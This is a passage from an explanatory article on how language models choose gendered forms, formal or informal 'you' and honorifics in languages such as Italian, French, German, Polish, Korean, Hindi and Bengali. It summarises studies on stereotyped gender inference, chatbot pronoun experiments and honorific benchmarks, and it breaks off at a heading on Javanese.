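To get such pairs, they put each sentence after "The man said" and "The woman said" and ran both versions through Google Translate. If the translations of the quoted sentence differed by no more than two letters in one word, they kept the translations as a pair. If the translations were identical, they treated the sentence as neutral and tested it with a phrase such as "he said" or "she said" attached.

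The models didn't have to answer anything. For each version, the researchers calculated *ℓ*, the average log probability that a model assigns to the words (strictly, to tokens, which can be parts of words). The masculine share is then

*r* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*ℓ*(feminine) − *ℓ*(masculine)</sup>)

(The paper prints the subtraction in the reverse order, which doesn't match its description of the score.) If the averages were −2.0 for the masculine and −2.2 for the feminine, *r* would be 0.55.

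A high *r* alone isn't evidence of a stereotype, because models tend to favor masculine forms regardless of content. Masculine forms are more common in the training data and often need fewer tokens. Rowe and colleagues therefore divided the average *r* for stereotypically masculine statements by the average for stereotypically feminine ones. A result above 1 means the content affects the choice of gender in the stereotypical direction.

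All 24 models scored above 1 on average across languages, and scores rose with model size within each family. Training a model to follow instructions didn't consistently lower its score. The models most strongly associated women with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with strength, toughness, professionalism and leadership. A few stereotypes were weak or reversed, including that men are providers.

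Only about a fifth of the dataset consists of pairs like the Slovak one, where the endings differ. The main results use neutral sentences with "he said" or "she said" attached, though the pairs with different endings pointed the same way. The models were also fairly small open ones, and the results measure probabilities rather than replies. But an assistant translating a user's "I am emotional" into Slovak has to choose one of these two endings, and it starts with this preference.

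### Reading a model's guess with a probe

A chatbot can hold information about the user's gender without ever mentioning it. Researchers look for such information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the numbers inside a model while it processes text. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes of the form

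*p* = *σ*(**x** · **θ**)

where **x** is a list of 5,120 numbers from one layer of Llama 2 13B, **θ** is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and *σ* converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. They added the words "I think the gender of this user is" to each conversation and took the numbers from that point. The best probe identified the user's gender in 94% of test conversations.

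A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also shifted the model's internal numbers towards "female" or "male" and compared the answers. For 28 of 30 questions, GPT-4 could tell which answer came from which setting.

Nineteen people then used a chatbot that displayed these readings. The readings for age, gender and education were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The chatbot suggested dresses to one man who had said nothing about his gender, and the display showed that the system had classified him as female. One woman got better answers after switching her setting to "male". The group was small and highly educated, so these results don't show how common such errors are among users in general.

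In 2026, an experiment with similar probes on the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B found a strong masculine default. On the probe's scale for male, an ordinary question with no clue to gender scored 0.94, "As a dad of three" scored 0.996, and "As a mum of three" scored about 0.5. The two words have equal and opposite effects on the scale the probe uses before converting to a score, which is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score. The neutral question is at 2.75, "dad" raises it to 5.5, and "mum" lowers it to 0, which is enough to cancel the masculine default but not to produce a female reading.

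Adding a single emoji changed the reading from male to female in 15% of the relevant messages and never changed it the other way.

The probe's reading depends on its training data as well as the model, so a reading of 0.94 doesn't mean that the model is 94% sure the user is a man. Chen and colleagues trained their probe on conversations that language models had invented. For a male user, they told the models to make sure that the conversation "reflects this user's gender", which encourages stereotypes. If the invented women used more emojis, the probe could have learned to detect emojis.

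Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided this problem by training probes only on plain introductions, with or without a stated gender. In the test conversations, a user might introduce himself as a man and then ask about stereotypically feminine hobbies such as designing clothes. By the end, the probes assigned the wrong gender to Llama 3.1 8B's users up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma 2 9B's answers also changed, and more of them mentioned the stereotyped gender.

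Asking a chatbot what it has inferred about a user isn't a reliable way to find out. When users hadn't stated their gender, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to direct questions such as "What is my gender?", even when the probes showed a clear shift.

A reply can also change without any inference about gender. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) rewrote 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style had more hedges, tag questions, "we" and words like "lovely", which earlier research associates with women. Requests in this style generally led to plainer, less formal documents, but asking the model to sign off with a woman's or a man's name made no difference. They suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender. The result for names seems to fit a simpler explanation, that the models were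 responding to the style itself. Women who write this way could still get a less formal job application.

### Match the ending, keep the advice

The student who wrote *indecisa* has already chosen the feminine form for herself. If the assistant replies with *indecisa*, it follows her choice without assuming anything about what women are like. If it replaces medicine with nursing, it has used the feminine ending to decide something unrelated to how she should be addressed.

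This distinction is harder to build into a model than to state, because the model has to keep track of the feminine to write *indecisa*, and the same information can then affect the list of courses. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) proposes separating content from presentation. The system first removes identity details that don't matter to the question, then produces the content, and finally adapts the presentation while checking that the content hasn't changed. An Italian version could remove gendered words from the request, choose the five courses, and add *indecisa* afterwards.

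Telling the model to ignore gender is less dependable. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) examined film recommendations after conversations that hinted at the user's race, gender or age. An instruction to ignore demographics sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped. Removing the model's internal signal for the hinted attribute worked as well or better, although how selectively it worked depended on the model and the attribute. In Italian, removing the signal for gender might also cause the model to miss feminine forms such as *indecisa* where they are needed, and a test based on film recommendations would not detect that error.

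Neplenbroek and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Pushing a model towards the user's stated gender worked well, but pushing it towards "no information" made it mention the stereotyped group more often when answering indirect questions. Knowing the right form is therefore useful even to a developer who wants less stereotyping.

The distinction has exceptions, because some questions depend on gender. The man who was offered dresses would have welcomed suggestions for men. If a user writes *Sono invitato a un matrimonio, cosa mi metto?* ("I'm invited to a wedding, what should I wear?"), the assistant can reasonably start with a suit, but it should say that it is suggesting menswear so that the user can ask for something else. By contrast, a question about degree courses is the same whether the user writes *indeciso* or *indecisa*.

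An assistant can use a guess about the user's gender to choose grammatical forms, but it should not use that guess to change its tone or advice. *Mind the Style* (2026) found some signs that a friendly chatbot helped women more than men, but no significant interaction between chatbot style and gender. It warns against automatically giving women a friendly style and men a direct one, and recommends letting users choose.

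A developer can check for the problem by sending the same request many times with each ending and comparing the advice. Some variation is normal, so the lists for *indecisa* should differ from the lists for *indeciso* no more than the *indeciso* lists differ from one another.

### When the ending belongs to someone else, or to nobody

Matching works only if the ending refers to the user. A man might paste in his sister's message, *Sono stanca* ("I'm tired"), and ask for help with a reply. The assistant can tell from the feminine ending how to address her in that reply, as in *Mi dispiace che tu sia stanca* ("I'm sorry you're tired"), but it can't infer his gender from it.

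Language learners may use the wrong gender for themselves. A woman studying Spanish may write *Estoy cansado* ("I'm tired") because her textbook lists the masculine first. If the assistant copies her, it repeats a mistake, but if it corrects her to *cansada*, it is guessing. A language tutor can simply explain that a man says *cansado* and a woman *cansada*. In an ordinary chat, one ending from someone who makes other agreement errors is weak evidence of gender, so it's better to word the reply without gendered forms.

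On a shared account, the gendered ending a user writes in the current conversation should override one remembered from an earlier conversation, and usually a stored preference too. If a family's tablet is set to the feminine and the current user writes *sono stanco* ("I'm tired", with a masculine ending), the assistant can use the masculine for this conversation without changing the setting.

The hardest case is a woman who uses masculine forms for herself. Polish women often use masculine job titles, so a job title on its own shouldn't count for much. In *Jestem lekarzem i nie spałam* ("I'm a doctor and I haven't slept"), the noun *lekarzem* is masculine but the verb *spałam* is feminine, and the assistant should follow the verb.

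Plurals are even less informative. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces Gemini 2.5's reasoning about a French speaker who said *Nous sommes heureux* ("We are happy"). Gemini treated the masculine *heureux* as a strong sign that the speaker was a man. But *heureux* could equally be a masculine generic, which a woman would normally use when speaking for a mixed group.

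A user may consistently use masculine forms for themselves, writing *sono stanco* ("I'm tired") and *sono andato* ("I went") throughout a conversation. That person may be a man, a non-binary person who prefers the masculine, or a woman who uses it from habit. The assistant can use masculine forms like *stanco* in reply to any of them, but it shouldn't call the user *signore* ("sir") or save "male" to its memory.

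## Formal and informal "you" in French and German chatbots

When a woman writes *je suis fatiguée* ("I'm tired"), an assistant can tell from the ending to use feminine forms for her, but not whether to call her *tu* or *vous*. Most languages that assistants serve raise some version of this problem. Of the 51 languages in *MASSIVE* (2022), a dataset of requests to virtual assistants, 21 have a two-way choice like the French one, eight have more than two levels of politeness, and in seven, polite speakers leave the pronoun out.

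### An experiment with a Swiss health chatbot

Ollier, Nißen and von Wangenheim ran the main experiment on this choice, reported in *The Terms of “You(s)”* (2022). In September 2019, they recruited 284 people aged 18 to 84 in Switzerland, 136 of them French speakers and 148 German. Each person went through the start of a conversation with Mia, a health insurer's prototype chatbot, choosing replies from buttons. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version of Mia that used the informal *tu* or *du* or one that used the formal *vous* or *Sie*, with the script otherwise the same.

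Participants then rated Mia on eleven measures. Two concerned sociability (how human Mia seemed and how enjoyable the chat was). Four concerned collaboration (trust, willingness to cooperate, how well Mia seemed to protect privacy, and how much participants worried about privacy). Three concerned the service (ease of use, usefulness and satisfaction), and two concerned intentions (to use Mia and to recommend it to a friend).

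In a separate question, participants rated which form they would prefer on a scale from 1 (informal) to 11 (formal). French speakers averaged 7.2 and German speakers 4.7, so each group leaned slightly in the direction the researchers had predicted. Age and gender made no significant difference. The German question itself addressed participants as *Sie*.

Ollier and colleagues expected the ratings to follow these preferences, with *vous* doing better in French and *du* in German. But the form of address had no significant overall effect (p = 0.52), and its effect didn't differ significantly between the languages (p = 0.89). The effect did depend significantly on the combination of language, gender and age (p = 0.005). This pattern appeared in all eleven measures except privacy worry and ease of use.

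The table shows the pattern for willingness to recommend Mia, on a scale from 0 to 9. Each figure is the difference between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old, calculated from the study's slopes.

| Participants | Informal (*tu*, *du*) | Formal (*vous*, *Sie*) |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking women | −2.7 | +2.7 |
| French-speaking men | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| German-speaking women | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| German-speaking men | −2.8 | +0.8 |

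Older French-speaking women rated Mia higher than younger women did when it said *vous*, and lower when it said *tu*. Older French-speaking men rated it lower than younger men did when it said *vous*. German speakers of all ages gave Mia similar ratings when it said *Sie*, but older people, especially men, rated it lower than younger people did when it said *du*.

These differences are large, but the evidence for them is weak. Dividing 284 people by language, gender and form leaves about 35 in each group, with ages spanning more than six decades. The −2.7 for French-speaking women with *tu* has a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to −0.4. The researchers had predicted that age and gender would matter but not in which direction, so many other patterns would also have confirmed their prediction. The nine measures are also not independent, because people who trusted Mia tended to say they would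 recommend it (a correlation of 0.84).

A designer mainly needs to know whether the two forms work differently for the same people. Only one such difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. French-speaking women's willingness to recommend Mia changed with age differently when they read *tu* than when they read *vous* (p = 0.019). No difference between *du* and *Sie* was significant after correction. Several of the other significant results compare French-speaking women who read *vous* with German-speaking men who read *du*, so they don't help a designer choose a pronoun.

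The oddest result came from older French-speaking men, who rated Mia higher with *tu* although French speakers of all ages had said they preferred *vous*. Ollier and colleagues attribute this to "hypothetical bias", the gap between what people say they want and how they react when they get it. Chance is at least as good an explanation in groups this small.

The test was also brief. People saw only Mia's introduction, and the whole session, including the questionnaire, took under six minutes on average. The study covers one health service in one country, so French speakers in Paris or German speakers in Hamburg may react differently.

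Ollier and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could collect users' demographic details early in the conversation and adapt its language to them. Letting users choose *tu* or *vous* would be simpler for this purpose. It takes one answer instead of two, reveals less about the user, and doesn't depend on a pattern that nobody seems to have replicated.

### Later studies changed more than the pronoun

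*Language Use in Conversational Agent–Based Health Communication*, a review of eleven publications on health chatbots' language, singled out the Swiss experiment as the most distinctive. Later studies tend to vary several features at once. In *The Effects of Health Care Chatbot Personas With Different Social Roles*, an expert called "Dr. Change" differed from a friendly peer in pronoun, form of address, and jargon. A third version, written to sound like an institution, avoided addressing the user directly.

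The closest experiment with a language model is *Mind the Style*, in which a ChatGPT-based chatbot gave directions on a map. People were more satisfied with the friendly version than with the blunt one, but the friendly version also offered encouragement and local tips, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of *du*. People who got written directions instead of a chatbot did best at the task.

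More and more companies in German-speaking countries are switching from *Sie* to *du* with their customers, according to *Pronominal Address in German Sales Talk* (Kretzenbacher and Hensel-Börner, 2024). A preference measured in 2019 may therefore understate how normal *du* now sounds from a company's chatbot.

### What assistants use by default

There is very little published evidence on how chatbots choose between formal and informal "you" in French and German. Fragonara (2025), in *Qu'est-ce qui fait qu'on puisse percevoir un objet*, describes a French conversation from 2024 in which the user told ChatGPT about being bored and then about a sad event. ChatGPT always addressed the user as *tu*, which Fragonara notes a person may take as a sign of closeness. But this was one personal conversation, and the summary doesn't report which pronoun the user used.

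Other French replies from the same period use *vous*. Doyen and Todirascu quote a Llama answer containing *de vous fournir une liste* ("to provide you with a list") and a Mistral Small answer that begins *Vous soulevez un point intéressant* ("You raise an interesting point"). The difference could come from the model, the topic or the user's wording. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often current assistants use each form in French or German.

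In Spanish, the informal "you" also varies by region. Much of the Spanish-speaking world uses *tú*, while Argentina and Uruguay use *vos*, which has its own verb forms. "You have" is *tú tienes*, *vos tenés* or, formally, *usted tiene*. *Transforming Tuberculosis Care* (2025), which describes a health assistant for patients in Argentina, gives the example *hacelo* ("do it"), where a *tú* speaker would say *hazlo*. An assistant that gives medical instructions has to choose between these forms in nearly every sentence.

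Most of the models tested in *It's the same but not the same* (2025) could identify *vos*. GPT-4o correctly answered 28 of 30 questions about the Spanish of this region, while Mistral 7B answered only ten. A model that recognises *vos* in a quiz may still not use it with someone in Buenos Aires. In *Crossing Borders Without Crossing Boundaries* (2025), Capdevila, Villa Turek and colleagues argue that a model should infer the user's region from the device's location and the user's wording. The wording is the better guide, since a Mexican on holiday in Argentina still says *tú*.

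For Polish, there is at least a written policy. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki et al., 2025) reproduces the guidelines given to the people who wrote training examples for PLLuM, a government-funded family of Polish language models. Under these guidelines, users' questions may be informal, but the model's replies should be formal unless the task calls for something else, such as an email to a close friend.

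### From training tags to a line in the prompt

Developers of translation software faced the choice first, because English "you" doesn't show whether to use the formal or informal form. Early systems also used the forms inconsistently. In *DiaBLa* (2019), people chatted across languages through a translation system, and French speakers mentioned inconsistent use of *tu* and *vous* among the most common problems. When two consecutive sentences each contained one of these pronouns, the basic system switched between them in 58 of 134 cases. A version that was also given the previous sentence switched in 45 of 128.

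One solution was a tag, which Google later used for gender. Sennrich and colleagues introduced it in 2016, and it worked like this for English to German:

1. A program checked whether the German half of each training pair used polite or informal forms.
2. It added a matching tag to the English half.
3. During training, the model learned that the "polite" tag went with *Sie* and the "informal" tag with *du*.
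4. The user, or the software, then chose the tag for each new sentence.

According to *One Source, Two Targets* (2021), which reused the data, 0.48 million of the 5.58 million training pairs were polite and 1.06 million were informal. The rest were neutral, so the model had to learn the distinction from just over a quarter of its examples.

SYSTRAN, a translation company, added the method to its software the same year. In a small English-to-Korean test, the output had the requested politeness 70–80% of the time, according to *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016). Changing the politeness setting also changed the meaning, at least slightly, in 7 of 50 sentences. DeepL, another translation service, also offers formal and informal settings for some languages.

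Where software had no such setting, the trick of adding a phrase like "She said to him:" sometimes worked for formality too. *Using natural language prompts for machine translation* (2022) put "Your majesty:" before English sentences in Google Translate, and in the paper's example this changed an informal "you" to a formal one. Language models made the trick unnecessary, since in *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* (2023), five example translations in the prompt were enough to control German formality with high accuracy.

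A developer can now choose the form of address with an instruction such as "Use *Sie*". *KI Übersetzungen (formal, informal)*, a thread on the support forum for the discussion software Discourse, recommends copying the standard translator and editing its instructions to get the right form in automatic translations. Chatbot users can do much the same with custom instructions. ITdaily's *From now on, determine the enthusiasm of ChatGPT yourself* lists warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, headings and lists as the options in ChatGPT's style menu, but mentions no setting for *du* or *Sie*.

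Training can also make a convention permanent. Pęzik and colleagues found that fewer than 100 good examples taught their models the rules of Polish emails, such as starting the first line after the greeting with a lowercase letter. A small model without this kind of training can mix forms of address within a single speech. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained only on Polish from before 1918. One of them wrote a declaration of love that began with a third-person verb, *nie może pani* ("you cannot, madam"), and continued with a second-person verb, *nie powinnaś pani* ("you should not, madam").

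### Copying the user's form

When there is no setting, the obvious rule is to answer *tu* with *tu* and *vous* with *vous*. It suits French and German, where adults usually use the same form to each other, and chatbots already copy much of their users' language. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in real ChatGPT conversations from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the formula

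Convergence = *P*(reply has the feature | message has it) − *P*(reply has the feature)

If ChatGPT used *tu* in 30% of all its French replies but in 80% of its replies to messages containing *tu*, its convergence on *tu* would be 0.5, the difference between the two rates. Blevins measured broader groups of words. For personal pronouns in English, ChatGPT scored 0.086 and its users 0.048. Across all function words (pronouns, prepositions and so on), ChatGPT converged about two to three times as much as its users in each of eight languages, including French and Spanish. ChatGPT therefore probably adopts a user's *tu*, but Blevins didn't test that separately.

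PLLuM's guidelines require a formal reply even when the user asks a question informally. A public office might reasonably want this, but in a casual chat the user could take the formality as a rebuff.

Copying the user's form also requires a message that shows it. Many commands show it in the verb. The prompts in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a study of the advice models give in different languages, include German *Antworten Sie auf Englisch* ("Answer in English", formal), Spanish *Responda* (formal) and Italian *Rispondi* (informal). A model that copies its user would therefore be more formal in the Spanish part of that study than in the Italian part, for reasons unrelated to either culture. But Germans also write commands in the infinitive, such as *Text kürzen* ("shorten text"), which fit either form. Search phrases and English messages that ask for a German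 answer don't show the form either.

German speakers say *du* even to dogs, so a user who says it to a chatbot isn't necessarily inviting the chatbot to say it back. Copying the user would also be wrong when a child says *Sie*, since an adult would answer with *du*.

German custom suggests that a chatbot should start with *Sie*. According to the Discourse thread, people often begin with *Sie* and switch to *du* only when both agree, perhaps after one asks *Dürfen wir uns duzen?* ("May we say *du* to each other?"). Traditionally, the older or more senior person makes the offer. A chatbot has no age or rank, but it serves the user, so it makes sense to let the user suggest *du*. Starting with *Sie* is also easier to correct, since going from *du* back to *Sie* can feel like a snub. A company that already uses *du* in its shops and advertising has a good reason to start with *du* instead.

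Copying the user's form of address fails most clearly when the assistant drafts a message to someone else. A trainee might type *Schreib eine Mail an Frau Weber* ("Write an email to Ms Weber"), using the informal *schreib*. If Ms Weber is the trainee's superior and the assistant uses *du* in the email, the trainee will appear to be offering her *du*. The way the user refers to the recipient is better evidence, because "Frau Weber" suggests *Sie* and "Anna" suggests *du*. *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (2019) lists similar clues in English dialogue. "Sir", "officer" and "your honour" require the formal pronoun, while "mom", "honey" and "pal" require the informal one.

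### When the polite form requires a gender

An assistant can say *Sie* without guessing gender, but not *pan* or *pani*. How much the informal Polish form helps depends on the tense.

| English | Language | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you send the file? | German | Hast du die Datei geschickt? | Haben Sie die Datei geschickt? |
| Did you send the file? | Russian | Ty **otpravil / otpravila** fajl? | Vy otpravili fajl? |
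| Did you send the file? | Polish | **Wysłałeś / wysłałaś** plik? | Czy **wysłał pan / wysłała pani** plik? |
| Can you send the file? | Polish | Możesz wysłać plik? | Czy może **pan / pani** wysłać plik? |

The words in bold depend on the addressee's gender. Formal address avoids guessing gender in Russian, as with *vy byli*, but requires a guess in the Polish present tense. The Polish past tense requires a guess whether the address is formal or informal. A Polish assistant could therefore avoid some guesses by using informal address, but a stranger who expects *pan* or *pani* might find that rude. For a single request, *Proszę wysłać plik* ("Please send the file") is usually the better choice.

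Even in German, a formal greeting can require the assistant to guess the user's gender. A formal letter opens with *Sehr geehrte Frau Weber* or *Sehr geehrter Herr Weber*, while the informal *Hallo Kim* works for anyone. *Guten Tag, Kim Weber* is a reasonable compromise when the assistant has only the name.

Pęzik and colleagues print a Polish email in the style of GPT-4 in which a student asks a professor for an appointment. The email gives "I would like" in both genders, *Chciałabym/chciałbym*, for the student to choose from, but its greeting, *Szanowny Panie Profesorze*, fits only a man. Unless the request specified a male professor, the greeting is a guess about the recipient's gender.

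In an example from *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024), Mistral Large gave two Russian translations of an English message ending "well done, you!", one with the informal *ty* and one with the formal *vy*. Both began *Ja tak rad* ("I'm so glad"), which only a man would write.

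## Honorifics in Korean, Hindi and Bengali

A German assistant has two words for "you" to choose from. A Korean assistant can usually leave "you" out, but it still has to choose a speech level. A car that warns its driver "Fuel is low" could use any of these three:

| Style | "Fuel is low" | Usual relationship | Suitable uses for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hapsyo* (formal polite) | *Gireumi bujokhamnida* | Strangers who have just met, or a speaker showing high respect | Greetings, safety alerts, formal reports |
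| *Haeyo* (informal polite) | *Gireumi bujokhaeyo* | Equals, and people in most everyday situations | Navigation, music and other routine tasks |
| *Hae* (casual) | *Gireumi bujokhae* | Close friends and family | Highly personalised assistants |

The last two columns follow *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a test of Korean in-car assistants. A stranger who said *bujokhae* would suggest that they regarded the driver as a close friend or an inferior. Korean has six speech levels in all. Yoon and colleagues note that two are becoming less common, and Jeong and colleagues describe a third, *haera*, as mainly a written style.

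These endings depend on the listener, but Korean also has a separate marker of respect for the person a sentence is about. In *Halmeoni osyeosseo?* ("Has Grandma arrived?"), the casual ending suits a friend or a sibling, while the *-sy-* inside the verb shows respect for the grandmother. An assistant therefore has to judge both relationships correctly to form a single verb.

### Eleven models in a Korean car

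Jeong and colleagues at BMW and the Korean university KAIST published their test in May 2026. It consists of questions a driver might ask about the car or the route, such as whether to be extra careful about speed on any stretch of road ahead. For each question, the researchers picked one of the three styles at random and told the model to answer in it. They tested eleven models, about half of them from Korean companies.

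They scored the style of each answer in three steps:

1. GPT-4o mini split the answer into sentences.
2. A program checked the ending of each sentence. A single sentence in the wrong style failed the whole answer.
3. Three language models judged the answers that passed, and the majority decided.

The second step was necessary because language models are poor judges of the two polite styles. Across eight candidate judges, agreement with human annotators on *hapsyo* averaged 56% without the program and 97% with it. The annotators found *hapsyo* the hardest. Their agreement with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for *hae*, 0.80 for *haeyo* and 0.65 for *hapsyo*.

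| Model | *Hapsyo* | *Haeyo* | *Hae* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 81% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49% | 83% | 96% |
| Qwen3 235B | 80% | 71% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64% | 43% | 97% |
| EXAONE 4.0.1 32B (Korean) | 77% | 34% | 82% |
| Solar Pro 3 (Korean) | 79% | 20% | 65% |
| Kanana 1.5 (Korean) | 29% | 7% | 77% |
| Average of all eleven | 65% | 47% | 85% |

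(The paper prints averages of 66%, 55% and 87%, which don't match its own rows.)

The models did worst at *haeyo*, the style Koreans use most in conversation. They typically mixed the two polite styles, as in *Gireumi bujokhamnida. Juyusoe deulleuseyo* ("Fuel is low. Please stop at a petrol station"), where the first sentence is *hapsyo* and the second is *haeyo*. Models made by Korean companies did no better, at least among the smaller models.

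Because one wrong sentence fails the whole answer, these scores make the Korean look worse than it would sound. A model that gets each sentence right 90% of the time, independently, will pass only 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 59% of its five-sentence answers. Koreans also mix the two polite styles in ordinary speech, so a driver might not notice a switch between them. A sudden casual *bujokhae* would be much more noticeable, but the paper doesn't count slips into the casual style separately. The strict rule still makes sense for a carmaker, which wants every sentence to fit the voice it has chosen for its cars.

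The test measured whether models follow an instruction about style. It didn't measure which style they choose without one, or how drivers reacted.

### The usual Korean default

According to Jeong and colleagues, AI assistants commonly default to *haeyo* because it sounds friendly but still respectful. It suits a user whose age and position the assistant doesn't know, since adults who aren't close can use it with each other without offence.

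*Haeyo* is a less suitable default for some tasks. Jeong and colleagues suggest *hapsyo* for safety alerts and formal reports, where *haeyo* can sound too relaxed. School essays normally use the plain written style, so an essay in *haeyo* reads like transcribed speech. The default is riskiest in messages the assistant drafts for the user to send. *Haeyo* may be too familiar for a letter to a company president and too distant for a text to an old friend, who might think something is wrong between them.

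### Respect for people in Hindi and Bengali biographies

Hindi and Bengali writers also have to decide how much respect to show the people they write about. In Hindi, "she is a doctor" is *vah chikitsak hai* in the plain form and *ve chikitsak hain* in the respectful form, which uses a plural pronoun and verb. Bengali has a separate respectful pronoun with its own verb endings. "He has said" and "she has said" are both *se boleche* in the plain form and *tini bolechen* in the respectful form.

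Wikipedia's editing policies don't specify when to use these forms, so its biographies show what volunteer writers do without a rule. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to check the opening paragraphs of more than 10,000 articles each in Hindi and Bengali for honorific forms, and to classify each article's subject by gender, age, fame, origin and other attributes. Nearly all the subjects were people, with a few gods, animals and fictional characters. On 100 sample articles per language, GPT-4o's judgments about honorifics matched native speakers' 93% of the time in Hindi and 85% in Bengali.

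Honorifics appeared in 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones. The published ratios imply that 82% of men and 68% of women received them in Hindi. The gap was much smaller in Bengali, with 88% of men and 85% of women. The Bengali article on Malala Yousafzai, the Pakistani campaigner for girls' education, uses honorifics for her, but the Hindi one does not.

Women and men in the articles may also differ in age or fame, so Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the contribution of each attribute with the others held constant:

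log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>gender</sub> + *b*<sub>fame</sub> + *b*<sub>age</sub> + *b*<sub>origin</sub> + …

Here *p* is the probability of an honorific. Exponentiating the difference between two coefficients, such as those for men and women, gives the ratio of their odds. In Hindi the coefficients are 0.45 for men and −0.34 for women, so the odds for men are *e*<sup>0.79</sup>, or about 2.2, times the odds for women. The table gives these odds ratios for Wikipedia and for paragraphs GPT-4o wrote about named people. A ratio below 1 means the second group was more likely to get the honorific.

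| Comparison | Hindi Wikipedia | Hindi GPT-4o | Bengali Wikipedia | Bengali GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men vs women | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Famous vs infamous | 5.0 | 15.8 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Local vs foreign | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Over 60 vs under 18 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 8.2 |

Infamous people include R. E. Dyer, the British officer behind the 1919 massacre at Jallianwala Bagh. Lord Lytton, another British figure, has no honorifics in either language. The effect of fame looks large, but only 83 Hindi articles and 130 Bengali ones were about infamous subjects. GPT-4o also judged a person's reputation from the same paragraph, so a missing honorific may have made someone look infamous. The regression also omits profession. If Hindi writers show less respect to actors than to politicians, for example, that could account for part of the gender gap.

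GPT-4o favoured women over men in its use of honorifics in both languages, and foreigners over local people in Hindi, so it didn't simply reproduce Wikipedia's pattern. The reasons can't be determined from the study.

How a model produced the text mattered even more. Mukherjee and colleagues also had six models write each paragraph in English first and then translate it. Honorifics were less common in the translated text for ten of the twelve combinations of model and language. GPT-4o used honorifics for named people in 85% of the Bengali paragraphs it wrote directly but in only 49% of those it translated. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share in Hindi fell from 80% to 38%. An English sentence like "She is a doctor" doesn't show how much respect the writer feels, so the model has to choose a level of respect when it translates.

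The study excluded "you" because the choice of form depends on the immediate relationship between two people, so its findings on fame have little bearing on how an assistant should address a user. The drop in translation is more relevant. A woman who asks for a Hindi version of her professional profile ("She leads a team of twelve") could get the plain *vah*, which an employer might find oddly familiar. The models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may handle this better.

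### Three Bengali words for "you"

*BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose among Bengali's three words for "you", a choice the Wikipedia study left out. *Apni* is for elders, people in authority and strangers, *tumi* is for peers and many younger people, and *tui* is for close friends, siblings and children. The researchers wrote 590 short scenarios set in Bangladesh, such as an elderly aunt speaking affectionately to her young niece, and asked twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which word the speaker would use.

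Most models were too polite much more often than too familiar. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B frequently chose *apni* where a Bangladeshi would say *tumi* or *tui*. Errors were most common in informal settings and when an older person spoke to a younger one. Sijan and colleagues suspect that the models learned mainly from formal Bengali text.

In 157 scenarios, the annotators accepted two of the three words. A model should be less certain in these cases, but five of the six models whose probabilities were available typically gave one word a probability of 1.00, as they did when only one answer was right. Some translation systems were similarly confident when a person's gender was ambiguous.

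These are multiple-choice questions about how one character addresses another. A chatbot talking to an unknown adult would be right to start with *apni*, so a bias towards it does little harm in that case. The bias is more likely to do harm in a children's learning app or in a message the assistant drafts from an aunt to her niece.

### Family words for relatives and strangers

Bangladeshis often address strangers with words for relatives, because using an older person's name alone can seem disrespectful. A teenager might call an elderly man *chacha* ("father's brother"). The right word depends on the stranger's age and gender, and sometimes on religion. For a man of about their own age, Muslims usually say *bhai* ("brother") and Hindus *dada* ("elder brother").

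Models often chose a word from the wrong religious community. For eleven of the twelve, these errors showed a statistically significant lean, generally towards Muslim words in Hindu settings, even when a scenario stated that the people were Hindu. Each model made only 24 to 65 such errors, so the exact rates are uncertain. But an assistant that called its users *bhai* or *dada* to sound friendly would be guessing their gender, age and religion, while *apni* requires none of these guesses.

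An assistant has less room to avoid the problem when a user asks for a message to a real relative. In Hindi, a father's elder brother is *tau* and his younger brother is *chacha*, so "Wish my uncle a happy birthday" doesn't contain enough information to choose the right word. *Recognized but Not Produced* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) tested whether models use the right word when the request does specify the relationship. Five open models wrote birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The best, GLM-5.1, produced an accepted term 72% of the time, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, did so 24% of the time.

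Some of these failures had nothing to do with family knowledge. Llama wrote all its Korean messages in the Latin alphabet, and the scoring program accepted only Korean script. GPT-OSS-120B never had that problem but still scored only 36%, although it picked the correct term 91% of the time when given four options. In one mistake, it called a maternal grandmother *dadiji*, the word for a father's mother. In Hindi, the five models together were 43 percentage points more accurate for relatives on the father's side than for their equivalents on the mother's side.

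A multiple-choice score can therefore greatly overstate how well a model writes actual messages, which is also a reason to be cautious about the Bengali results.

### Javanese changes the vocabulary

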